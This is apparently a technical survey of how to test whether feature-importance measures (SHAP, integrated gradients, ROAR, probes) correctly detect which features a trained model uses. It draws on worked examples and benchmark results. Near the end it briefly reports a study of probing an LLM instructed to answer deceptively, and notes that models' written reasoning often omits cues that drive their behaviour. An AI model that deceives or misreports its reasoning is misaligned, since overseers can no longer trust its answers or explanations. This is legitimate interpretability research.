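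SHAP and nuSHAP often rank features differently, but the comparison can't show which ranking is better. Marques-Silva and colleagues take nuSHAP as the standard and count SHAP's departures from it as errors. Someone who wants to know how a feature moved the output away from its average could just as well take SHAP as the standard and count nuSHAP's departures as errors. Sparse sampling may also explain some of the disagreement on MNIST, where nuSHAP had only about 2,900 sampled inputs for 784 pixels.

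### Zero at one input and zero everywhere

Enouen and Liu reply to critics of SHAP that a score of zero at one input does not show that the model ignores the feature. In their example, f = cos(2πx1) + sin(2πx2), with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The SHAP score of x1 is cos(2πx1), which is zero at x1 = 1/4 even though f depends on x1. The zero means that the contribution of x1 at that value equals its average contribution. They recommend examining the score as a function of the whole input, for example by checking whether its variance is above zero.

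The example of Létoffé and colleagues passes this test. Its SHAP scores at all four inputs are as follows.

| Input | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/4 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The score of x1 is zero at two inputs but not at the other two, and its average absolute value is 1/4. An analyst who looks at the scores for all four inputs will correctly conclude that the model uses both features.

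This reply does not answer the complaint about single predictions. Scores for other applicants do not help an applicant who wants to know what could have changed a decision, and the SHAP scores at (1, 1) point to the wrong feature. Enouen and Liu would say that SHAP is the wrong tool for the applicant's question, because it measures how far each feature raises or lowers the output, not how sensitive the output is to a change. That is a fair description of SHAP, but it means that a local score of zero is no evidence that the prediction would stay the same if the feature changed.

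Enouen and Liu also explain that the cancellation occurs because SHAP divides the effect of each interaction equally among the features involved. At (1, 1), x1 by itself adds 1/4 to the average output and x2 by itself adds 1/2, but their interaction subtracts 1/2. Half of that goes to each feature, which leaves 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. They therefore suggest training an additive model, which has no interactions, on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. This check helps with cancellation, but not with zeros like the one at x1 = 1/4, because the model in that example is already additive.

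Even a zero score at every input in the data does not show that a model ignores a feature if the features are dependent. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model for data that lie on a ring in two dimensions. With marginal removal, the first feature's score is zero everywhere on the ring, although the model's output there depends on that feature. Marginal removal also uses the model's outputs for inputs off the ring, and they chose those outputs to make the score zero.

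A smaller example shows how this can happen. Let X1 and X2 be copies of one fair coin flip, and let f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 1) = 1, f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 1) = 2. Changing x1 alone changes the output by 1 at every input. At (1, 1), the average output is 1/2. With marginal removal, it is 1 if we know only x1 and 3/2 if we know only x2, so

φ(1) = ½ · (1 − ½) + ½ · (1 − 3/2) = 0.

The score at (0, 0) is also zero, so an analyst who averages the absolute scores over real data will get zero for X1, just as they would for a model that uses only X2. The score is 1/2 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but these two inputs never occur.

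Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider every input that combines values the features take individually in the data, including combinations that never occur there. They prove that a feature's marginal SHAP score is zero at all of these inputs if and only if the model does not use the feature on them. In practice, they recommend shuffling each column of the data separately, calculating SHAP scores for the shuffled rows, and averaging the absolute scores for each feature. They also prove that if a feature's average is small, removing the feature has little effect on the predictions. This result holds for Kernel SHAP even if it approximates the exact scores poorly.

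This gives analysts a sound way to discard features with SHAP, which averaging over the original data does not. Like permutation importance, this method still covers only values that occur in the data.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Many explanations of neural networks use the gradient, which gives how fast the model's output changes with each feature at one input. A feature can have a zero slope and a nonzero SHAP score at the same input, or the reverse. In the cosine example, the SHAP score of x1 is zero at x1 = 1/4, but the slope there is −2π, its steepest value. At x1 = 0, the slope is zero and the SHAP score is 1, its maximum.

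A zero gradient means only that very small changes to a feature have almost no effect on the output. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. In networks that saturate in this way, the feature responsible for a confident prediction can have a zero gradient.

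Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

IG(j) = (x_j − b_j) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_j (b + t·(x − b)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

For the model above with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. With a single feature and a continuous model like this one, the score always equals f(x) − f(b).

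Integrated gradients can give a zero score to a feature the model uses, because positive and negative slopes can cancel along the line from the baseline to the input. Let f(x) = x·(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 1. The output rises to 1/4 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0, so the two halves contribute 1/4 and −1/4 and the score is zero. The plain gradient at x = 1 is −1, which shows that the model uses x. At x = 1/2, the plain gradient is zero, but the integrated gradients score is 1/4.

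The score also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1/2 instead of 0, the score at x = 1 would be −1/4. A feature always scores zero when its value equals its baseline value, as age did when the lender chose a baseline with the applicant's own age.

Both methods have the dummy property, since the slope for an unused feature is zero everywhere. For a network whose output is continuous and made of straight pieces, a slope of zero across the whole input space also proves that the feature is unused. This does not hold for decision trees, because their output is constant except for sudden jumps. A tree that applies the earlier rule of approving every income above 50,000 uses only income, but its slope is zero at every income except the threshold, so integrated gradients calculated from its slopes are zero too.

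## Testing importance measures on models whose reliance is known

We can test whether a measure gives correct zeros only on a model whose used and unused features we already know. The small formulas in earlier sections qualify, but nobody can tell which inputs a trained network uses by looking at its millions of weights. Researchers have therefore set a network's weights by hand, applied measures to the function that generated the outcome in simulated data, or planted a feature in real data and trained a network on the result. Planting gives the most realistic models, but we are least sure which features they use, because the network may not learn to use the planted feature.

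### Planting a feature does not ensure its use

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other showed a round object in each of these places. The network classified both images correctly. When the researchers tested it on the central and edge objects separately, it classified both edge objects correctly but put both central objects in the same class. It had evidently learned to tell the images apart by the objects near the edge, so a measure that gave the central objects low scores would have been right. A benchmark that required high scores for every object placed in the images would have counted those low scores as errors.

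*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out this mistake in earlier benchmarks. In one dataset, dogs and birds each had their own kind of background, and the dataset's creators expected all the importance to fall on the background. But a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on these images was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both. They also criticise the benchmark in Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019). Yang and Kim expected foreground objects that correlated with the label to have high importance in a background recognition task, although a network could do the task from the background alone.

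If adding or removing a planted feature changes a network's output while everything else stays the same, the network uses that feature. Showing that the network uses nothing else is much harder, because a feature is unused only if no change to it ever affects the output. Planted features are therefore better for catching measures that give zero to a used feature than for catching measures that assign importance to an unused one.

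### Simulated data with a known function

Raskutti and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by computing importance on the function that generated the outcomes. They used ten kinds of dataset, including the chains on which SAGE did badly, each with six designed features and twelve noise features. For each kind they drew seven datasets with 50, 500 and 5,000 examples. They computed permutation importance, integrated gradients and the variance of the partial dependence curve on the true function, but they had to fit new models for LOCO and MDI.

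The researchers judged each measure by the share of its total importance that fell on irrelevant features, with zero as the ideal. They kept the scores fixed and changed only the definition of "irrelevant". In one kind of dataset, for example, the six designed features form three pairs of near copies, and the function uses both members of each pair. If a measure gives these six features equal scores and the noise features zero, none of the importance falls on unused features, but half of it falls on redundant ones if we count one member of each pair as redundant.

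The table shows which measures gave high scores to which features. "Yes" means a high score is correct by that standard, and "no" means it is a false positive.

| Features | High scores from | Used by the true function | Informative alone | Informative given the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused near copies of used features | Correlation | No | Yes | No |
| Early links in the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y | Correlation, SAGE | No | Yes | No |
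| Used near copies of used features | Permutation importance, integrated gradients, partial dependence | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Noisy squares of used features | Lasso | No | Yes | No |

The Lasso's score in the last row is correct for the Lasso's model, which is linear and so needs the column that already contains the square. When the true function used both members of a pair, the Lasso gave the near copies a coefficient of zero, which is wrong for the true function but also correct for the Lasso's model.

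LOCO also depends on what the new models learn. When the outcome depended only on interactions, those models failed to learn the interactions, so LOCO missed the features involved. This failure is evidence that the interactions are hard to learn from a limited sample, not that the true function ignores the features.

Partial dependence probably did well on the function 3·(x1·x2 + x3·x4 + x5·x6) only because of sampling error. The features are independent and average zero, so the curve for x1 should be flat, as in the earlier example x1·x2. But in a sample of 500, the average of x2 typically differs from zero by about 0.045, which gives the curve a slope of about 0.13. The curves for the twelve unused features are exactly flat, so all the importance falls on used features and the measure gets a perfect result.

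### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues also built networks whose every step is known. In their main task, the network has to name the colour that covers the most pixels, not counting the background. Its parts use the function ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole number x,

G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The expression ReLU(G(x, N − 1) − G(x, N)) is then 1 only if x equals N. Three such detectors, one each for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, recognise a particular colour, and later layers count the pixels of each colour. One of these networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

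No pixel meets the definition of an unused feature for this network, because recolouring any pixel could change a count. The researchers therefore define the correct answer separately for each image. They treat a pixel in a coloured patch as relevant, because replacing it with the background colour changes a count, and a background pixel as irrelevant.

They combined two quantities into an F1 score: precision, the share of a method's importance that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, how fully its scores cover those pixels. A method passed with an F1 score of at least 0.5, which is lenient. A method with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.7 would pass, although 60% of its importance falls on pixels that should get none. Whether a method passed often depended on its settings:

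| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | With the background colour as baseline | With a black baseline |
| Occlusion, which covers parts of the image | With the background colour as cover | With an incorrect colour as cover |
| LIME, which scores whole segments of the image | With segments from the program SAM | With segments from Felzenszwalb's algorithm |
| DeepSHAP | When the sign of the scores was ignored | When positive and negative scores were tested separately |

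A failure shows that a method is unreliable for at least one network of this type, but a pass does not show that it is reliable for others. A failure can also depend on the choice of baseline. Some of the networks are designed to react to unfamiliar colours, imitating how trained networks behave on inputs unlike their training data. Black is unfamiliar in this task, so changing a background pixel to black can change such a network's output. A nonzero score for that pixel would then be correct relative to a black baseline, but the benchmark counts it as an error because it assumes a different baseline.

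Researchers can also use the hand-built networks to check other tests of importance measures, such as deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and records how the output changes, while insertion adds them in that order. Zhang and colleagues ranked the importance measures by each test and compared the rankings with those based on the known relevant pixels. The rank correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion on networks that did not react to unfamiliar colours, but fell to 0.47 and 0.02 on networks that did. An insertion test on a trained network could therefore rank the measures almost at random.

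### Shortcuts planted in photographs

Zhou and colleagues made trained networks use a planted feature. They took photographs of two bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so the birds carried no information about the label. They then altered part of every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness. Without this alteration, no classifier could have an expected accuracy above 50%. Of 100 networks trained on these images, 70 had a test accuracy above 95%, which they could hardly have reached by chance.

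The researchers expected almost all the importance to fall on the region where the alteration appeared or, in images with a negative label, would have appeared. None of the five methods they tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its importance falling on the region, which covered 40% of the image.

Some of the remaining 31% may not be false credit. High accuracy proves that a network uses the altered region, but the rest of the image could still affect its confidence without changing the predicted class. Some pixels outside the region may even help, since a network can judge whether someone has brightened part of a photograph by comparing that part with the rest.

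Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether a network relied on a signal by adding that signal to images and checking whether its predictions changed. In one experiment, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to predict age groups. They then added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other groups. If more than 85% of these moved to the pre-puberty group, they counted the network as relying on the tag. They counted a network as normal if fewer than 10% of images moved to the class being tested, for every signal and class they tried.

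They compared the importance maps for tagged images with a map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a network that relied on the tag and the second is for a normal one.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
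| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag even for normal networks. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map resembled the tag more closely when the network did not rely on the tag than when it did. Some of the importance given to the tag may be correct, because a tag that rarely changes the predicted class can still change the probabilities slightly. But someone looking at such a map cannot tell whether the tag controls the network's predictions or barely affects them.

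The methods also missed some real reliance. When the planted signal was a blurred background, none of them reliably revealed it. In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, even when the researchers had warned participants about such signals. The median was 2 only among warned participants who used TCAV, which tests a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations and presents a more optimistic view of whether some can reveal unknown spurious correlations.

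### Shortcuts planted in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens (words or parts of words) in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one token indicated the label. In another, that token indicated the label only if a second token was also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens determined the label. They tested BERT, a 2018 language model, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

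To confirm that the models had learned the shortcuts, they were tested on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. These models classified at least 99.7% of the texts correctly, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Results were very similar when the shortcut contradicted the original label.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for the IMDB film reviews. For the two shortcuts that use a pair of tokens, a method that always finds only one token of the pair gets 0.50.

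| Model and method | One token | Token in context | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
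| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but summarize them differently. A language model represents each token as a vector, so the gradient for a token is also a vector. One row uses the mean of its entries, where positive and negative values can cancel, and the other uses its length, where they cannot. This choice determined whether the method found almost every planted token or missed most of them. The best method for BERT was also among the worst for the LSTM on pairs of tokens, so success on one type of model is weak evidence of success on another.

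These tests check whether a measure gives its top ranks to the words a model is known to rely on, but not whether it gives zero to words the model doesn't use. The models still classified ordinary reviews about as accurately as before, so they must also have used other words.

Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labeled positive and with "a" in those labeled negative. The networks were more than 97% accurate, so they must have relied on the articles. Yet over 11 training runs, the articles got an average of 10.3% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. An attention weight near zero is therefore poor evidence that a network ignores a word.

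These results may not carry over to current large language models, which are far larger and can learn more abstract shortcuts. The OLMo-2 models that Shaib and colleagues trained would be a natural test, since changing the grammatical pattern sharply reduced their accuracy. But the pattern spans a whole sentence, so it is unclear what score each word should get. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

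### When credit for suppressors counts as an error

Some benchmarks take the correct answer from the data instead of the model. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses 40,000 generated images for each of several tasks that require a network to recognise shapes made of four blocks. Only pixels in the shapes are designed to relate to the label, and the benchmark counts importance anywhere else as a false positive. In some versions, neighbouring pixels share smoothed noise, which makes pixels outside the shapes suppressors, as in the EXACT images.

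The researchers tested 16 methods on three types of network. Smoothing the background usually made the explanations worse by the researchers' standard. They acknowledge that suppressors can improve predictions, but argue that people expect an explanation to highlight features related to the outcome.

The networks may well have relied on these suppressors. A linear classifier was 89.7% accurate when the noise in each pixel was independent and 100% accurate when the noise was smoothed, even though the researchers gave the shapes less weight in the smoothed images. This suggests that the classifier used the noise shared between pixels to reduce the noise in the signal. Pixels inside the shapes could account for part of that reduction, so the comparison does not prove that the classifier used pixels outside them. One could test this by changing only the outside pixels and checking whether the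 output changes. If it does, a score of zero for all of them would be false, although the benchmark would count it as correct.

A method can score well on this benchmark without describing the model. In two of the tasks with smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge-detection filter did better than nearly all the importance measures. The filter processes only the image, so it cannot show which pixels the network uses.

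*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) continues this line of work, using XAI-TRIS and brain scans with artificial lesions. Reducing the importance given to suppressors can help someone locate a lesion, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what the model relies on, because a suppressor the model uses may get a score of zero.

### Randomizing the weights

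An importance measure can be tested without knowing which features a network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values and checked whether the importance maps changed. Zhang and colleagues recount that some methods produced the same maps as before.

A method that fails in this way does not describe what the network has learned. Its maps must come from something that randomizing does not change, such as the input image or the network's architecture. The edge filter would fail this test completely, despite its good results on XAI-TRIS.

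Passing this test shows only that the scores depend on the weights, so the scores can still be wrong. In the earlier example with two copies of a coin flip, let f = w1·x1 + w2·x2 and let the input be (1, 1). With conditional removal, each feature's SHAP score is (w1 + w2)/4. For model A, whose weights are 1 and 0, both scores are 1/4. Replacing the weights with the random values 0.6 and −1.4 changes both scores to −0.2. The measure therefore passes the test, even though it gives model A's unused feature the same score as its used one.

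A trained network and a randomized one can also produce similar maps when the importance measure has not failed. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero whatever the weights are, because the pixel already equals its baseline. For a handwritten digit on a black background, the two maps will therefore agree over most of the image. A fair comparison has to exclude the pixels whose scores could not have changed.

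## Checking what a particular trained model relies on

An analyst can check whether a trained model uses a feature without first computing importance scores. For some models, the analyst can prove that a feature is unused. The analyst can also change the feature's value and see whether the output changes, which is possible with any model that can be run.

### Proofs that a feature is unused

A linear model uses exactly the features that have nonzero weights. A forest does not use a feature if none of its trees splits on it, and a neural network does not use an input if all the weights leading out of it are zero. A forest can also split on a feature without using it, and a network can have nonzero weights on an input without using it, because later splits or weights can cancel the effect. These checks must also cover any columns calculated from the feature, since a model with a weight of zero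 on age still uses age if it has a nonzero weight on age squared.

For a single decision tree, we can determine whether the tree uses feature j by comparing pairs of leaves. Two leaves can receive inputs that differ only in feature j if their conditions on all the other features are compatible. The tree uses feature j if and only if some such pair has different outputs. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

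A formal verifier is a program that can search for two inputs to a neural network that differ only in the feature being checked and get different outputs. If it finds such a pair, the network uses the feature. If it proves that no such pair exists within some range of inputs, the network does not use the feature in that range. *Fairify* (2022) applies this approach to protected attributes such as race. It splits the range into smaller regions and, in each region, removes neurons that cannot affect the decision. Suppose x2 enters a network only through a neuron that computes ReLU(x2 − 5). In a region where x2 lies between 0 and 1, that neuron always returns 0, so the network does not use x2 there.

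Such proofs take a lot of computation, and *When to Trust AI* (2023) recommends them for systems where safety or security is critical. Proving something about one prediction is usually easier. *VeriX* (2022) checks whether a prediction can change when some features vary by up to a fixed amount, and returns either a proof or a counterexample. The procedure in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) lets features take any value. It labels a feature necessary if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, so some features labelled necessary may not matter.

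### Changing one feature

If we can't find a proof, we can change one feature of an input, hold the rest fixed and compare the two outputs. A single difference proves that the model uses the feature, whatever its importance score, unless the output is partly random, as when a language model picks its words at random. For such a model, we can compare the probabilities of the possible answers, or run the unchanged prompt many times to see how much the answers vary.

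If the output never changes, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials. Let one trial consist of a randomly drawn input and a randomly drawn new value for the feature, and let p be the share of all such trials that would change the output. The probability that n independent trials all show no change is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, the affected share is therefore at most about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 trials. If the output always lies between 0 and 1, its average change is also at most 0.003, because no single change can exceed 1.

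The trials have to be independent. If we make a thousand changes to the records of ten applicants, n is 10, not 1,000, and the limit is 26%. Testing many features also weakens the guarantee. To have 95% confidence that the limits on 100 features all hold, we have to set each at about 7.6/n instead of 3/n.

The limit covers only the kind of input the analyst sampled. If a model uses race only for applicants over 80 and the sample contains none, no number of trials will reveal that use.

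*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) applied this kind of test to models that answer questions about images. When the researchers altered well-known optical illusions so that the correct answer was reversed, many models gave the same answer as before. Such a model can answer correctly for every original illusion by recalling what people usually say about it. The test shows that the altered details did not determine the answer, but it does not show that the model ignored the image, since the model presumably had to recognise the illusion.

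Asking a language model what it relied on cannot replace testing it with changed inputs. According to studies cited in *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026), models' written reasoning often leaves out cues that drive their behaviour.

### Realistic changes and groups of features

Unrealistic changes, such as altering only one of two identical features, can prove that a model uses a feature but are a poor guide to how much that feature matters in practice. It is therefore worth testing both realistic and unrealistic changes and reporting the results separately. In the lending example, an analyst could change only race on every form, then repeat the test using only forms from postcodes where both groups live.

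With images, the edit itself can affect the output. For example, covering a hospital's mark with a grey square also adds a square to the image. A control edit, such as placing a grey square of the same size elsewhere, shows how much of the effect comes from the square. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input without the content being tested instead of deleting that content, and uses an equal number of random deletions as a control.

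Changing one feature at a time can miss redundant features. Suppose X1, X2 and X3 are copies of one coin flip, and the model returns the majority value. Every real input is (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1), so changing any one feature leaves the majority the same. No number of these single changes would reveal that the model uses all three features. Changing any two features together always reverses the output.

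With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. An analyst can instead change the suspected feature together with all the features that correlate with it, and split the group if the output changes. But a group test can miss reliance that changing a single feature would reveal, so both tests are needed. If X1 and X2 are copies and f = x1 − x2, replacing both with another person's values leaves the output at 0, while replacing only one usually changes it.

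### The impossibility theorems

Direct tests matter more because some questions about a model cannot be answered from its importance scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves this for methods that are linear and complete (meaning they satisfy the efficiency axiom), which include integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal removal.

Suppose a model adds up separate functions of its features, f = f1(x1) + f2(x2). Integrated gradients then gives x1 the score f1(x1) minus f1 at the baseline, and SHAP gives it f1(x1) minus the average of f1. The table shows four possibilities for f1, for an input with x1 = 2 and a baseline of 0. The question in each case is whether a slight change to x1 would change the output.

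| f1 | Score of x1 | Slope at x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance between x1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller of x1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each score can occur whether or not the output would change. Suppose an analyst who sees a score of 1 says "yes, the output would change" with probability q. The analyst then detects the real effect in the last function with probability q, and raises a false alarm for the function above it with the same probability. In the worst case, any rule that detects more real effects therefore also raises more false alarms, which is no better than guessing.

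The proof has two main assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough for behaviour near the input to vary independently of behaviour further away, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Some reference inputs must also lie outside the neighbourhood in question. We can then keep the model fixed near the input and change it elsewhere until the score takes any value we choose.

Querying the model directly avoids the problem because it evaluates the model at the inputs in question. Running the model at x1 = 1.9 and x1 = 2.1 distinguishes the functions in each pair. A function that could wiggle between those points requires more queries. If its slope never exceeds L and the checked points are a distance h apart, the function can differ from the nearest checked value by at most L·h/2 between them.

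The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a model's behaviour near one input, and it also defines the task of finding spurious features locally. The dummy property still holds, so a nonzero exact score from either method proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. The theorem does not cover SHAP with conditional removal. It also considers the worst case over a rich class of models, so it does not show how often the scores are misleading for models that people train in practice.

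Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that whether an explanation is informative depends on the class of models. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample more than the prediction being explained does by itself. Marginal SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but limiting the depth makes them informative. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if both the slope and how fast it changes have known limits.

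This does not contradict the dummy property either. A nonzero SHAP score for a tree proves that the tree uses the feature. But a deep tree can use the feature only in regions so small that a sample of any given size would probably miss them. The score therefore does not show whether the feature affects many predictions, which is what the 3/n limit addresses.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, about rankings of correlated features. If two equally good models rely on different copies of a feature, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so it cannot be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two copies unranked. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. The result is a problem for anyone who wants one ranking for all good models, but not for someone checking a single model, because that model's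 ranking doesn't have to match any other's.

Some practitioners consider such criticism excessive. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* acknowledges many of the faults and treats them as guidance for research, but argues that waiting for perfect methods means never getting anything done. That argument is reasonable when scores only suggest which features to test, since a poor suggestion then just wastes a test.

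### Deletion tests and retraining

Analysts usually score a deletion test by removing features in order of importance and measuring the area under the curve of the model's output, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes. A small area counts as a good result because it means the output fell quickly. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to the words of transcripts read by a language model that detects dementia.

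Deletion tests the original model directly, but it often creates inputs unlike any in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

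Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked share with the average colour, train new networks from scratch and measure their accuracy. By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did far better.

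But ROAR has the same limitation as LOCO, because it tests new models. A ranking that correctly puts X1 first for model A gets no credit for doing so, because the new model can use X2 instead. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model and that redundant features can hide a fall in accuracy. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of the dataset's key features, whereas deletion without retraining measures the particular model.

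A fall in accuracy after retraining is better evidence that the original model used at least one of the deleted features. If it had used none of them, it would be just as accurate on the altered data, so a well-trained replacement should do at least as well.

In one experiment, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, all containing a large shared disturbance and only four containing a signal about the outcome. Deleting the other 12 from a least squares model quickly reduced its accuracy, but retraining without them did not. The fitted model relies on these 12 features as suppressors, using them to subtract the disturbance from the other four, although Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining was wrong to treat them as important. A retrained model can subtract the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with one another.

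ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to any model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each photograph in a bird dataset and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they deleted scattered random pixels and 28.2% when they deleted one random rectangle, although neither choice used information about a network. They then blurred existing importance maps, which cannot add information about the model. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant that fills in the deleted pixels instead of retraining.

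ROAD addresses another fault, that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. If a map highlights a handwritten digit perfectly, deleting those pixels leaves a grey silhouette of the digit. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead trains the existing model a little further on inputs with random parts missing, then deletes no more of an input than was missing during that training. The model has then been trained on similar deletions, but the extra training may change which features it relies on. For a question about one particular model, the safest choice is to leave the model unchanged, replace the features with plausible values and compare the effect to that of equally large random replacements.

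### Information that a network contains but does not use

Some properties, such as whether a statement is true, are hard to change in the input. Researchers look for these in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They train a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to predict the property from the activations. If the probe is accurate, the property is decodable. But the network may never use that information, just as model A can receive X2 and not use it.

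*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and measuring the effect on the output. To remove the information, it trains a linear probe, deletes the direction in the activations that the probe relies on, and repeats this until no linear probe can recover the information. Across several grammatical properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal on a language model's word predictions. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), removing information about the relations between words did not affect a model's performance on a task that seemed to require that information.

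*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found a similar gap in newer language models. It tested eight models on 80 questions in which the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense. A linear probe recovered the correct answer from each model's activations at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared decoding with removal inside Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. They told the model to answer deceptively whether statements were true, and used an existing probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 components, then ranked these by how closely each matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only about 12% of the top components were the same in both rankings.

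Removing 16 to 54 components that were on both lists reversed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing components that only the probe ranked highly reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. The probe-only components had the largest effect on the probe's reading. When the researchers ranked the components on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller: removing shared components reversed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only ones reversed 8.5%. The probe-only components are therefore less important to the answer than the shared ones, but the model still uses them.

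*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a cleaner separation between a sentiment probe and the model's output in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing about 168 components that contributed to the probe but not to the output changed the probe's score from −0.47 to 2.40 without reversing any outputs.

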